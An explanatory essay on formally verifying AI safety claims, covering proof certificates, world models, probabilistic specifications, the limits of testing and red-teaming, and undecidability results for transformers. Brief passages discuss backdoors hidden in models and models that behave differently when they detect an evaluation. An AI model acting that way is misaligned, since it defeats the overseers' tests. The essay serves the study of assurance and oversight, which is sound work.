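# Proving that an AI system meets a safety specification: verifiers and auditable proof certificates

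## What a verifier and a proof certificate are

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. Chip designers use it routinely, and it has a good record on small, critical software such as device drivers. Testing can reveal faults but only covers the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every case that the mathematics describes, even when there are infinitely many.

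A *verifier* is the whole procedure that tries to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification within a world model. The AI system is a model with fixed weights, plus any surrounding software included in the claim. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to what it does, including what is uncertain. If the verifier succeeds, it issues a *proof certificate*, a data object that somebody else can use to confirm the claim without repeating the search for the proof.

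The arrangement comes from ordinary formal methods. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe it as taking a system S, an environment E and a property Φ as inputs and returning yes or no. Jeannette Wing explains in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) that specifying E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. This matters little for most software, because engineers define correctness against a fixed machine that they know well. But *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that AI systems often act in environments that their designers only partly know.

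### A robot that must not touch people

The owner of a robot that carries goods across a warehouse floor where people also walk might want a guarantee that it will never touch anyone. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proved something close to this for a broad class of controllers. These were conventional control algorithms with no neural network, which makes the proof easier, but the example still has all the parts of a safety proof.

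Their world model lets people move however they like, up to a top speed V. The robot can accelerate at up to A and brake at b, and at most ε seconds pass between control decisions. Without this time limit, the controller might never run, and no proof could succeed.

The obvious specification, "never touch a person", fails immediately, since a person can walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove *passive safety*: whenever the robot's speed is above zero, its distance to every obstacle is above zero too. The robot achieves this by accelerating only when the gap to the nearest person is larger than

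v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)),

where v is its current speed. Otherwise it brakes or, if it is already standing, stays put. The first term is the robot's braking distance and the second is how far a person can walk while it brakes. The rest pays for the reaction time: at worst the robot speeds up for ε seconds before it can decide again, then has extra speed to shed, and the person keeps coming throughout.

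Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at 1 m/s², and decides every tenth of a second, while people walk at no more than 1.5 m/s. The formula then gives 1 + 1.5 + 0.53, or about 3.03 metres.

Now suppose that someone runs straight at the robot at 3 m/s from 3.1 metres away. The gap is large enough for the robot to accelerate. A tenth of a second later it brakes as hard as it can, but it is still moving at nearly 1 m/s when they collide. With V set to 3 m/s, the formula would have required a gap of 4.76 metres. The proof is correct, but it assumes that nobody in the warehouse runs. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can show the absence of bugs in the model, but it "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

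The specification limits the claim in the same way. Passive safety allows a robot to stop in front of a fast cart that has no room to avoid it, so a robot that does this could still be certified as passively safe. Every certificate is relative to its world model and its specification, so nobody can assess a claim of "certified safe" unless both are stated.

### Verdicts and certificates

Suppose the robot's manufacturer runs a verification tool and sends the warehouse owner the tool's verdict, "safe". The owner learns only what the tool printed, and has to trust the tool, the people who ran it and the manufacturer's honesty in reporting the result.

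An "unsafe" verdict is usually easier to check than a "safe" one. As Seshia and colleagues note, a tool that returns "unsafe" typically supplies a *counterexample*, a concrete course of events that violates the specification, and anyone can replay it. Only some tools supply a proof with a "safe" verdict.

The owner is missing a witness, which is evidence that lets a user check a program's answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a much simpler problem, deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, while a certifying program also supplies a witness. If the answer is yes, the witness is the colouring, and the user checks that each line has one red end and one green end. If the answer is no, the witness is a closed loop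 with an odd number of lines, which can't be coloured because the colours would have to alternate around it. The user can see that this loop rules out a colouring without knowing how the program found it or why every network that can't be coloured contains one.

A verifier that issues certificates has two parts. The *prover* searches for a proof, and it can be arbitrarily large, complex and opaque. The *checker* is a small program that confirms that each step of the finished proof follows. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) timed both on small programs that filter network traffic. Their prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds to find a safety proof when it needed no human help. Their checker, about five pages of C code, validated a proof in roughly 1 to 3 milliseconds.

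Nobody has to trust the prover, since a false claim has no valid proof. A buggy or malicious prover can only waste time or produce invalid proofs, which the checker rejects. This is the main attraction for AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that people could let a powerful AI write the proofs and then check them, whether or not that AI is aligned with human interests. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say a proof checker is a few hundred lines of human-written code, and that code is all that humans would need to understand.

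A dishonest prover could supply a valid proof of an easier statement, so the checker has to make sure the proof is of the right one. In Necula and Lee's design, the recipient first derives the statement that needs proving from the program it received, and then checks the proof against that statement. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the proof will almost always stop matching. In the rare cases where it still matches, the altered program is also safe.

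The *trusted base* is everything that must still be right for us to rely on an accepted certificate. It includes the checker, the computer that runs it, the code that translates the system and the specification into formulas, and the rules of inference. It also includes the world model, the specification, and the assumption that the system in the proof is the one on the warehouse floor. The rules of inference are easier to get wrong than they look. In school arithmetic, adding 8 to a number and then subtracting 8 always returns the original number. Necula and Lee could adopt that rule only with a condition, because on a 64-bit processor it fails for values that do not fit in a register. A small checker greatly reduces one part of the trusted base but does not change the others.

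### Proved, violated, unknown

In practice, a verifier can return three outputs, one more than Seshia and colleagues describe. It can return "proved" with a certificate, "violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown", which means that it ran out of time or memory or that its method was too coarse to settle the question.

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every claim in its class instead of answering "unknown". Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "proved" is complete. The difficulty is building a verifier that is sound and also settles enough claims to be useful.

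When a verifier is split into a prover and a checker, a fault in the prover makes the verifier less complete, because some true claims go unproved. Only a fault in the trusted base can make the verifier unsound, meaning that it accepts a false claim. A rejected certificate is therefore weak evidence about the system and is sensibly read as "unknown". McConnell and colleagues make the same point about their witnesses, noting that when the checker rejects one, the user cannot tell whether the answer was wrong or only the witness was.

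"Violated" is also relative to the world model. Modellers often choose an *over-approximation*, a simpler description that includes every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. The warehouse model is one. It limits only how fast people move, so a person in the model may reverse direction at full speed in an instant. A safety proof that covers such people also covers real ones, provided that they keep to the speed limit. But a counterexample that depends on such a reversal would be little evidence of a problem in any real warehouse. Seshia and colleagues expect that for a car in rush-hour traffic, this kind of modelling would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice. Over-approximation therefore makes "violated" answers less reliable without weakening "proved" ones. That suits a safety certificate, but somebody has to sift out the false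 alarms.

### From proof-carrying code to "guaranteed safe AI"

McConnell and colleagues trace the practice of checking answers with a witness to al-Khwarizmi's ninth-century book on algebra, which describes a partial check for multiplication. The line of work that leads to AI safety began in the 1990s with operating systems. Necula and Lee wanted the kernel, the core of an operating system, to run untrusted code at full speed, so they required the code's supplier to attach a safety proof, and called the result *proof-carrying code*. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* generalized the idea to any host that receives a program from a source it does not trust.

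In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed extending proof-carrying code to AI, and eventually to the hardware that AI runs on. They expected machine learning to find proofs too complex for people. They also predicted, controversially by their own account, that the proof-carrying programs in use would generally not be neural networks, because they considered the inner workings of these networks "far too messy" to verify easily. The networks would instead help discover the algorithm and the proof, and developers would deploy a program that is easier to verify.

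*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed in 2024. Its lead author David Dalrymple worked at the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, and its seventeen authors included Seshia, Wing, Tegmark and Omohundro. They claim no novelty for the three-part architecture, and suggest that the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon described in 1961, arguably had it already. What they add is a name for the family of approaches and a definition. A guaranteed safe AI system is one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. (There may be one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and likewise for specifications.) The definition sets these conditions:

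- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee or "other comparable assurance".
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

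The paper allows a wider range of guarantees than its abstract suggests, where the verifier provides "an auditable proof certificate". Allowing probabilistic guarantees loses little, because a statement such as "The chance that the moving robot touches someone during a shift is below one in a million" can be a theorem with a certificate that a checker can confirm.

An asymptotic guarantee is much weaker. It means that an estimate of the risk approaches the true value as computation grows without limit. When someone has to decide whether to deploy the system, the estimate may still be far off, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far. Dalrymple and colleagues seem to agree, since their scale of verifier strength places plain asymptotic convergence below the levels they want for strong guarantees. Anyone offered a "guaranteed safe" system should therefore ask which kind of guarantee it has.

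The formal version in the paper's appendix is looser still. It defines a system as a policy π, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single distribution, because some uncertainty comes without probabilities, such as which way a person will step. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier V "computes or estimates" that number and returns a set of possible values, and the system qualifies if that set falls within permissible limits. For the robot, ψ might be the probability of contact while moving, and V might return the range from 0 to one in a million.

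In this version, V returns numbers and no proof, so it delivers only a verdict. An algorithm that merely estimates ψ need not be sound, because the appendix doesn't require the true value to lie in the set that V returns. The appendix also permits a V that never terminates and keeps issuing better estimates. A certificate in the sense of Necula and Lee satisfies the definition's condition on guarantees, but so do many things that are not certificates.

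The condition on the world model is the hardest to meet, and no proof can establish that it holds, because the proof takes the model as given. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how this limits the confidence a proof can support. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step (ε is now an error rate, not a reaction time), then a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will comply.

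The warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second, or 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If its world model fails once in a million steps, a flawless proof of passive safety supports a confidence of about 75% for a single shift. The true figure may be much higher, since most model errors would not lead to a collision, but the proof does not justify assuming so. Reaching 99.9% this way would require an error rate of about 3.5 in a billion steps.

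## Writing a safety claim that can be proved

A prover needs an exact statement. "The warehouse robot is safe" is too vague, and "the robot never touches anyone" is too strict. A safety claim has to specify what counts as the system, which starting states and inputs are allowed, how long the claim lasts, which property must hold, and which world models to consider. Changing any of these can turn a true claim into a false one.

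Most safety claims of this kind fit one general form:

*For every world model M in a set W, the probability that the system violates the specification in M is at most p.*

The set W contains every version of the surroundings that the claim's author won't rule out, and the claim has to hold in the worst of them. The probability covers chance events within one version, such as whether somebody is in the next aisle. The number p is the risk that people have decided to accept. Setting p to zero gives an absolute claim, like the passive safety theorem of Mitsch and colleagues, where W covers every way that people could move below the top speed V.

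The order of the parts matters too. One fixed system has to be safe enough in every M. Showing that for every M there is some system that is safe in it would be much easier, but of little use to the warehouse owner, who doesn't know which M is the real one and so can't tell which system to buy.

### A robot with four states

A small model makes these choices concrete. Suppose that the robot is always in one of four states: in an open aisle, near a person, finished with its delivery, or in contact with a person. "Contact" means touching someone while the robot is moving. The delivery ends when the robot finishes or makes contact. The other two states lead on with these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

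| From | To open aisle | To near a person | To finished | To contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Near a person | 0.95 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

This is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Those probabilities already take the robot's decisions into account. A world model normally gives separate probabilities for each action the robot could take, which makes it a *Markov decision process*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that fixing the policy determines which actions the robot takes and leaves a Markov chain. A software update that changes the policy therefore produces a different chain.

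Let x be the probability that the robot ever makes contact if it starts in the aisle, and y the probability if it starts near a person. From the aisle, the robot can make contact only after coming near a person, which happens with probability 0.1, so x = 0.1y. Near a person, it makes contact immediately with probability 0.01 and returns to the aisle with probability 0.95, so y = 0.01 + 0.95x. Solving the two equations gives x ≈ 0.0011 and y ≈ 0.011.

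### The system, its starting point and its time limit

"The system" in a safety claim can be the robot's neural network alone, or it can include other parts of the robot. If the claim covers only the network, the world model has to include a description of how the sensors, the brakes and any emergency stop behave. If the claim also covers the emergency stop, the verifier has to analyse its software too. This extra work can be worthwhile, because a simple stop mechanism may make the whole robot provably safe even when little can be proved about the network.

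The starting state matters just as much. A limit of 0.002 on the probability of contact holds if the robot starts in the aisle, but if it starts near a person, the probability is more than five times the limit. The claim doesn't cover an operator who switches the robot on next to a colleague. Assumptions about inputs also restrict what the claim covers. If it assumes that distance readings are accurate to within five centimetres, it doesn't cover a robot with a dirty sensor. Allowing every conceivable reading would cover that robot, but then the claim would probably be false.

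In the four-state model, the safety claim covers only one delivery, which can take any number of steps. If the robot makes 300 deliveries in a shift, each starting afresh in an open aisle, a limit of 0.002 on the chance of contact per delivery allows up to a 45% chance of at least one contact per shift. To keep the chance per shift below one in a million, the limit per delivery would have to be about 3 in a billion.

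Errors in the world model also accumulate with every step, so long claims are more exposed to them. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could deploy a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of their paper, concedes that it is an open question how far ahead a verifier can guarantee safety, but argues that even short guarantees would help a great deal. A short claim should also require the period to end in a state from which a backup controller can recover. Otherwise, a robot heading for someone at full speed may satisfy "no contact in the next half-second" and still be certain to hit them.

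### Outputs and outcomes

Some properties concern only the system's inputs and outputs, such as "Whenever the distance sensor reads less than three metres, the controller does not accelerate." Others concern what happens as a result, such as whether the robot hits anybody. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can handle only the first kind.

An output property needs fewer assumptions because nobody has to model pedestrians or brakes, but proving it guarantees less. A robot can obey the rule about the sensor and still run someone over because the sensor failed to detect them.

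An outcome can be easier to specify than the behavior of a component. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so a car's pedestrian detector has no complete formal specification. A collision is much easier to define, using the positions of the car and the pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues, following Seshia and colleagues, therefore recommend specifying the safety of the whole vehicle when its parts are hard to specify. This moves the difficulty to the world model, which now has to describe how streets and pedestrians produce camera images.

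Both routes are hard for a chatbot. Whether a piece of advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so an outcome property would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. A verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

An outcome property also needs a baseline. A hospital can't demand that patients treated with the help of an AI system almost never die, because some would die whatever the system did. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This accounts for harm that would have happened anyway, but it requires the world model to predict what would have happened without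 the AI system.

### Two formulas in temporal logic

English is too ambiguous for a checker, so engineers often write properties in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment". With v for the robot's speed and d for its distance to the nearest person, passive safety becomes

G (v > 0 → d > 0),

or "at every moment, if the robot is moving, its distance to the nearest person is above zero". This formula belongs to *linear temporal logic* (LTL), and any single course of events either satisfies it or doesn't.

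Limiting a risk requires a language that can also express probabilities. One that Dalrymple and colleagues mention is *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which dates from 1994. In PCTL, the limit on contact is

P≤0.002 [F contact],

or "the probability that contact ever happens is at most 0.002".

A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies both formulas. The buyer will therefore also want a claim, for instance, that the robot finishes its delivery without contact with probability at least 0.99. Researchers call this a *reach-avoid* property, because the system has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. This claim also holds in the four-state model, where the probability is about 0.9989.

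The choice of specification language affects how much computation verification needs. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies models that give a range for each probability instead of an exact value. It reports that checking a formula on these models takes polynomial time for PCTL but is PSPACE-hard for LTL, which means at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

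Neither language defines the word "contact", so the author has to define it using quantities in the world model, such as a distance of zero or a force above some threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a neural network to supply the definition when a concept is too hard to write by hand. The proof then shows only that this network will rarely label an event as contact, not that its labels match what people care about.

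### When nobody knows the probabilities

The table above treats every probability as known. In practice, people estimate some probabilities from limited data and can't justify any number for others. The second case is called *Knightian uncertainty*, and it often applies to human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every one. If the set includes everything people might do, the model is an over-approximation.

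The simplest way to build a set of world models is to replace each probability with a range. Suppose the manufacturer can establish only that the robot comes near a person with probability 0.05 to 0.15 and that, once there, it makes contact with probability 0.005 to 0.015, returns to the aisle with probability 0.94 to 0.96, and finishes with probability 0.03 to 0.05. The set W then contains every table that fits these ranges and whose rows each add up to one.

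Suilen and colleagues describe verification over such a set as a game against an opponent, "nature", who picks the worst table. A quick way to find nature's best move is to give every outcome its lowest allowed probability, then add the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. Near a person, the lowest probabilities sum to 0.005 + 0.94 + 0.03 = 0.975, which leaves 0.025. Contact is the worst outcome, so it gets 0.01 of this and reaches its maximum of 0.015. The other 0.015 goes to returning to the aisle, because a robot in the aisle may still hit someone later and a robot that has finished can't. Nature also raises the chance of meeting a person to 0.15.

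The probability of contact is now 0.0026. The claim is false for this set, even though it is true for the original table, which is in the middle of the ranges. The manufacturer can either collect more data to narrow the ranges or make a weaker claim, such as a bound of 0.003.

The general form starts with "for every" instead of using an average because an average depends on how likely each table is to be right, and those probabilities may be guesses. If there were a 10% chance that the worst table was right and a 90% chance that the original was, the average risk would be about 0.00125, well under the limit. That average is reasonable if there is good evidence for the 10%, but if the 10% is a guess, the average is no more reliable than the guess.

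Ranges can also be too pessimistic, because they ignore links between the numbers. Suppose the warehouse has two kinds of shift:

- On busy shifts the robot often meets people (0.15), but they are alert and contact is rare (0.005).
- On quiet shifts it meets few people (0.05), but they are careless (0.015).

The probability of contact is below 0.0009 on either kind of shift, so the claim is true after all. The figure of 0.0026 was calculated for a warehouse where everyone is careless, which the ranges allow but which does not exist.

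The author could avoid this false alarm by listing only the two models. Checking two models is easy, but Suilen and colleagues report that with large sets and links between states, evaluating even a fixed policy can be NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The shorter list also assumes that a shift stays busy or quiet throughout a delivery. If the shift can change during a delivery, the robot may meet people at the busy rate and then pass them at the careless rate, and the risk returns to 0.0026.

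The model checkers PRISM and Storm can do these calculations with *robust value iteration*, which assumes the worst case at every state and repeats the calculation until the probabilities settle. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses finite models with ranges to represent more complicated systems, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case chance of satisfying a reach-avoid property.

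### The robot claim in full

With all the choices made, the claim for the original table reads:

*Take the robot with its present controller, sensors and brakes. Start it in an open aisle and let it run until it finishes one delivery or makes contact, however many steps that takes. In the world model given by the four-state table, the probability that it ever touches a person while moving is at most 0.002.*

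Here W contains a single model, so the claim assumes that the probabilities in the table are exactly right. This assumption makes the claim very easy to prove, and the certificate needs only one number for each state.

### How strong a guarantee the verifier gives

Two verifiers can examine the same claim and deliver very different kinds of assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them on a scale from 0 to 10:

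| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that results are comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: an automated tool varies its inputs according to how the system responds |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states |
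| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same eventual coverage, with a search that starts where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | As level 7, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check |

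They accept levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong guarantees. Levels 6 and 7 offer only asymptotic guarantees, whereas at level 8 the user also knows how much is left to search.

By contrast, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) extended the agency's programme to levels 7 to 9, so it accepted asymptotic guarantees as long as the method includes adversarial training. That may be sensible for a research programme, but not for a buyer who has to decide this month.

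Level 10 adds less than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues say that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since a small checker can confirm them. But level 9 doesn't require a certificate, so a buyer who wants one should ask for it separately.

### Proof compared with testing

A developer can also support a claim by running the system many times and counting failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure. If the rate were one in a million, the chance that n trials all succeed would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 million. A robot that makes 300 deliveries a day would need more than 27 years to make that many.

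It is easy to ask for too little evidence of safety. A car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. Yet Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles.

A safe system can also fail a strict test. To show by testing that the robot's risk is below 0.002, a tester needs about 1,500 deliveries without contact. The robot in the four-state model has a true risk of 0.0011, which meets the limit, but it would complete 1,500 deliveries without contact only about one time in five. The tester would normally have to run many more deliveries and allow for a few contacts.

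These numbers hold only if the trials resemble deployment. Human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the earlier miles would then be a poor guide to later safety. Deliberate sabotage is a worse problem because trials can miss it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that somebody can hide a backdoor in a model so that the backdoor is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A proof that a property holds for every input in a set covers the trigger even if nobody knows what it is, provided the trigger is in the set.

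*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a language model into harmful outputs. Kaur asks how much a clean result should change the beliefs of someone who is unsure whether the model's rate of harmful outputs is p or p/2. After n independent prompts without a harmful output, the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

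This works well for common harms. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean run on all of them cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth. If p is 0.1%, the odds fall only to 77% of what they were. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when p is 1% and 46,049 when p is 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot even halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

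Kaur argues that developers should publish the upper limit that their benchmark results support for the rate of harmful outputs. For example, zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts supports a rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the messages, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

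Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign that fails to break a model provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a p of 0.1%. But if the campaign also broke 85% of acceptable models, its failure would be only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. Testers can use this argument only if they have measured how often their methods succeed on models known to be unsafe, and if the model under test does not behave differently when it detects an evaluation.

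Proof and testing also work together, because the probabilities in a world model usually come from trials, and a proof can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components. If each is known to fail at most once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. Testing the pair directly would take 3 million trials, while testing each component takes about 3,000, with 95% confidence for each. This reduction depends on the failures being independent, which they would not be if a single fault, such as a power cut, could affect both components at once.

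## How hard verification is, and which systems are out of reach

A safety claim can be precise and true but still impossible to certify in practice. There may be no algorithm that settles every claim of its kind, or one may exist but take longer than the age of the universe to run, or the shortest proof may be too long to store. These limits have different causes, and a system that avoids one may still face another.

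### Questions that no algorithm can settle

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a given property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*.

The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. For any program P, one can write a robot controller that keeps the robot parked while P runs and drives it into the nearest person if P halts. This controller is safe exactly when P never halts. A verifier that could decide whether every controller is safe could therefore decide whether every program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

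Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides safety for all programs, so a sound verifier for arbitrary programs will sometimes have to answer "unknown" or run forever. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, as Mitsch and colleagues did for a broad class of robot controllers. An engineer who needs a proof can write the program so that the proof is easy, for example by giving every loop a maximum number of rounds. The warehouse owner can refuse a controller that first runs an unexplained program P.

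The theorem does not apply to many neural networks. A *feed-forward* network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops, so it always halts. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a specification language for these networks based on linear arithmetic. An algorithm can decide whether any claim in that language is true of a network built from ReLUs, which compute max(0, z).

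### Transformers and recurrent networks

Verification becomes undecidable again when the input can have any length. The claim "no prompt makes this model produce the forbidden output" covers infinitely many prompts unless it limits their length. Theorists usually study a simpler version, in which a network accepts or rejects each text and the question is whether it accepts at least one. If "accept" stands for "produce the forbidden output", the network is safe if it accepts none.

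Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) showed in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that it is undecidable whether a transformer encoder, which reads a text and returns a verdict without writing any text itself, accepts at least one input. Their proof uses tiling puzzles, in which the player lays tiles from a given set so that all neighbours match. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution. For any puzzle, they construct a four-layer transformer that reads a list of tiles and accepts it only if it describes a correct solution. The transformer uses attention, which relates one position in a text to others, to find the neighbours each tile must match. An algorithm that could decide whether such a transformer ever accepts could therefore also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

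These idealized encoders compute with unlimited precision and attend only to the positions with the highest score, whereas real models use a function called softmax to spread attention over many positions. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether softmax would change the answer. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that the problem is still undecidable for softmax transformers, even with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can count how often each word occurs and check whether the counts solve a polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide for every such transformer whether it ever accepts an input.

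Verification is also undecidable for other architectures. Bollig's notes include a proof for recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and update a memory. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves the same for state space models, a newer alternative to transformers. Verifying a simpler machine in place of a recurrent network requires checking that the two behave alike. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) shows that this check is also undecidable in general, even when the simpler machine has finitely many states.

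Language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer are more powerful still. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, and so any program, if the length of these steps is unlimited. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for softmax attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. Rice's theorem therefore applies in full to models with no limit on the length of their intermediate steps.

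Real hardware removes the idealizations. Every number has a fixed number of bits and every deployed model has a maximum input length, so a verifier could in principle try every input. The question becomes decidable, but it stays hard:

- **With a limit on input length**, it is NP-complete for both transformer encoders and state space models, measured against the size of the network and the limit. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones that belong to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs.
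- **With a fixed number of bits but inputs of any length**, it is PSPACE-complete for a common type of state space model. For transformer encoders it is NEXPTIME-hard, so the worst cases certainly take exponential time.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that the question is even harder for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other, such as the most recent match. For these it is EXPSPACE-complete, which means as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A small transformer of this kind can be built to accept only a complete record of a binary counter running from all zeros to all ones, using attention to compare each entry with the one before. The transformer's size grows only modestly with a number n, while the counter has 2ⁿ bits. At n = 10, the counter has 1,024 bits, and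 the shortest text that the transformer accepts has more than 10³⁰⁸ entries.

Nobody will ever send a model such a text, so limiting a safety claim to inputs that fit in the model's context window loses nothing of practical value. This limit avoids both undecidability and these enormous counterexamples, but the prompts that fit are still far too numerous to try one by one.

### A logic puzzle inside a ReLU network

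Even a small feed-forward network can be hard to verify. Suppose that simple linear inequalities define which inputs are allowed and which outputs are forbidden. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. They showed that this is hard by encoding a well-known logic problem in a network.

The puzzle, called 3SAT, consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of *clauses*, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every such puzzle.

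Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate the clause above:

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

The clause fails only when x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. In that case the expression inside the ReLU is 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, and the output is 0. For any other values, at least one of the subtracted terms is 1, so the expression is zero or negative, the ReLU returns 0, and the output is 1.

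The network has one such unit for each clause and adds up their outputs. With 400 clauses, the sum reaches 400 exactly when every clause is true, so the safety claim "the output always stays below 400" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that could quickly settle every claim of this kind could also quickly solve every such puzzle.

However, the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the three subtracted terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so each clause unit outputs 1 and the sum reaches 400 for every puzzle, including those without a solution. The proof has to exclude such inputs, and linear inequalities alone can't do this because any that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

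Katz and colleagues added a unit for each input that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small number, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that it doesn't. With ε = 0.1 and x = ½, both ReLUs return 0, which satisfies the requirement. In fact every x from 0 to 1 does. A later version by Katz and colleagues corrected the mistake, and Sälzer and Lange gave their own correction, the unit

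ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The two ReLUs together measure how far x is from ½, so the result is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The forbidden outputs are now those where each of these units returns zero and the clauses add up to 400, and the proof works.

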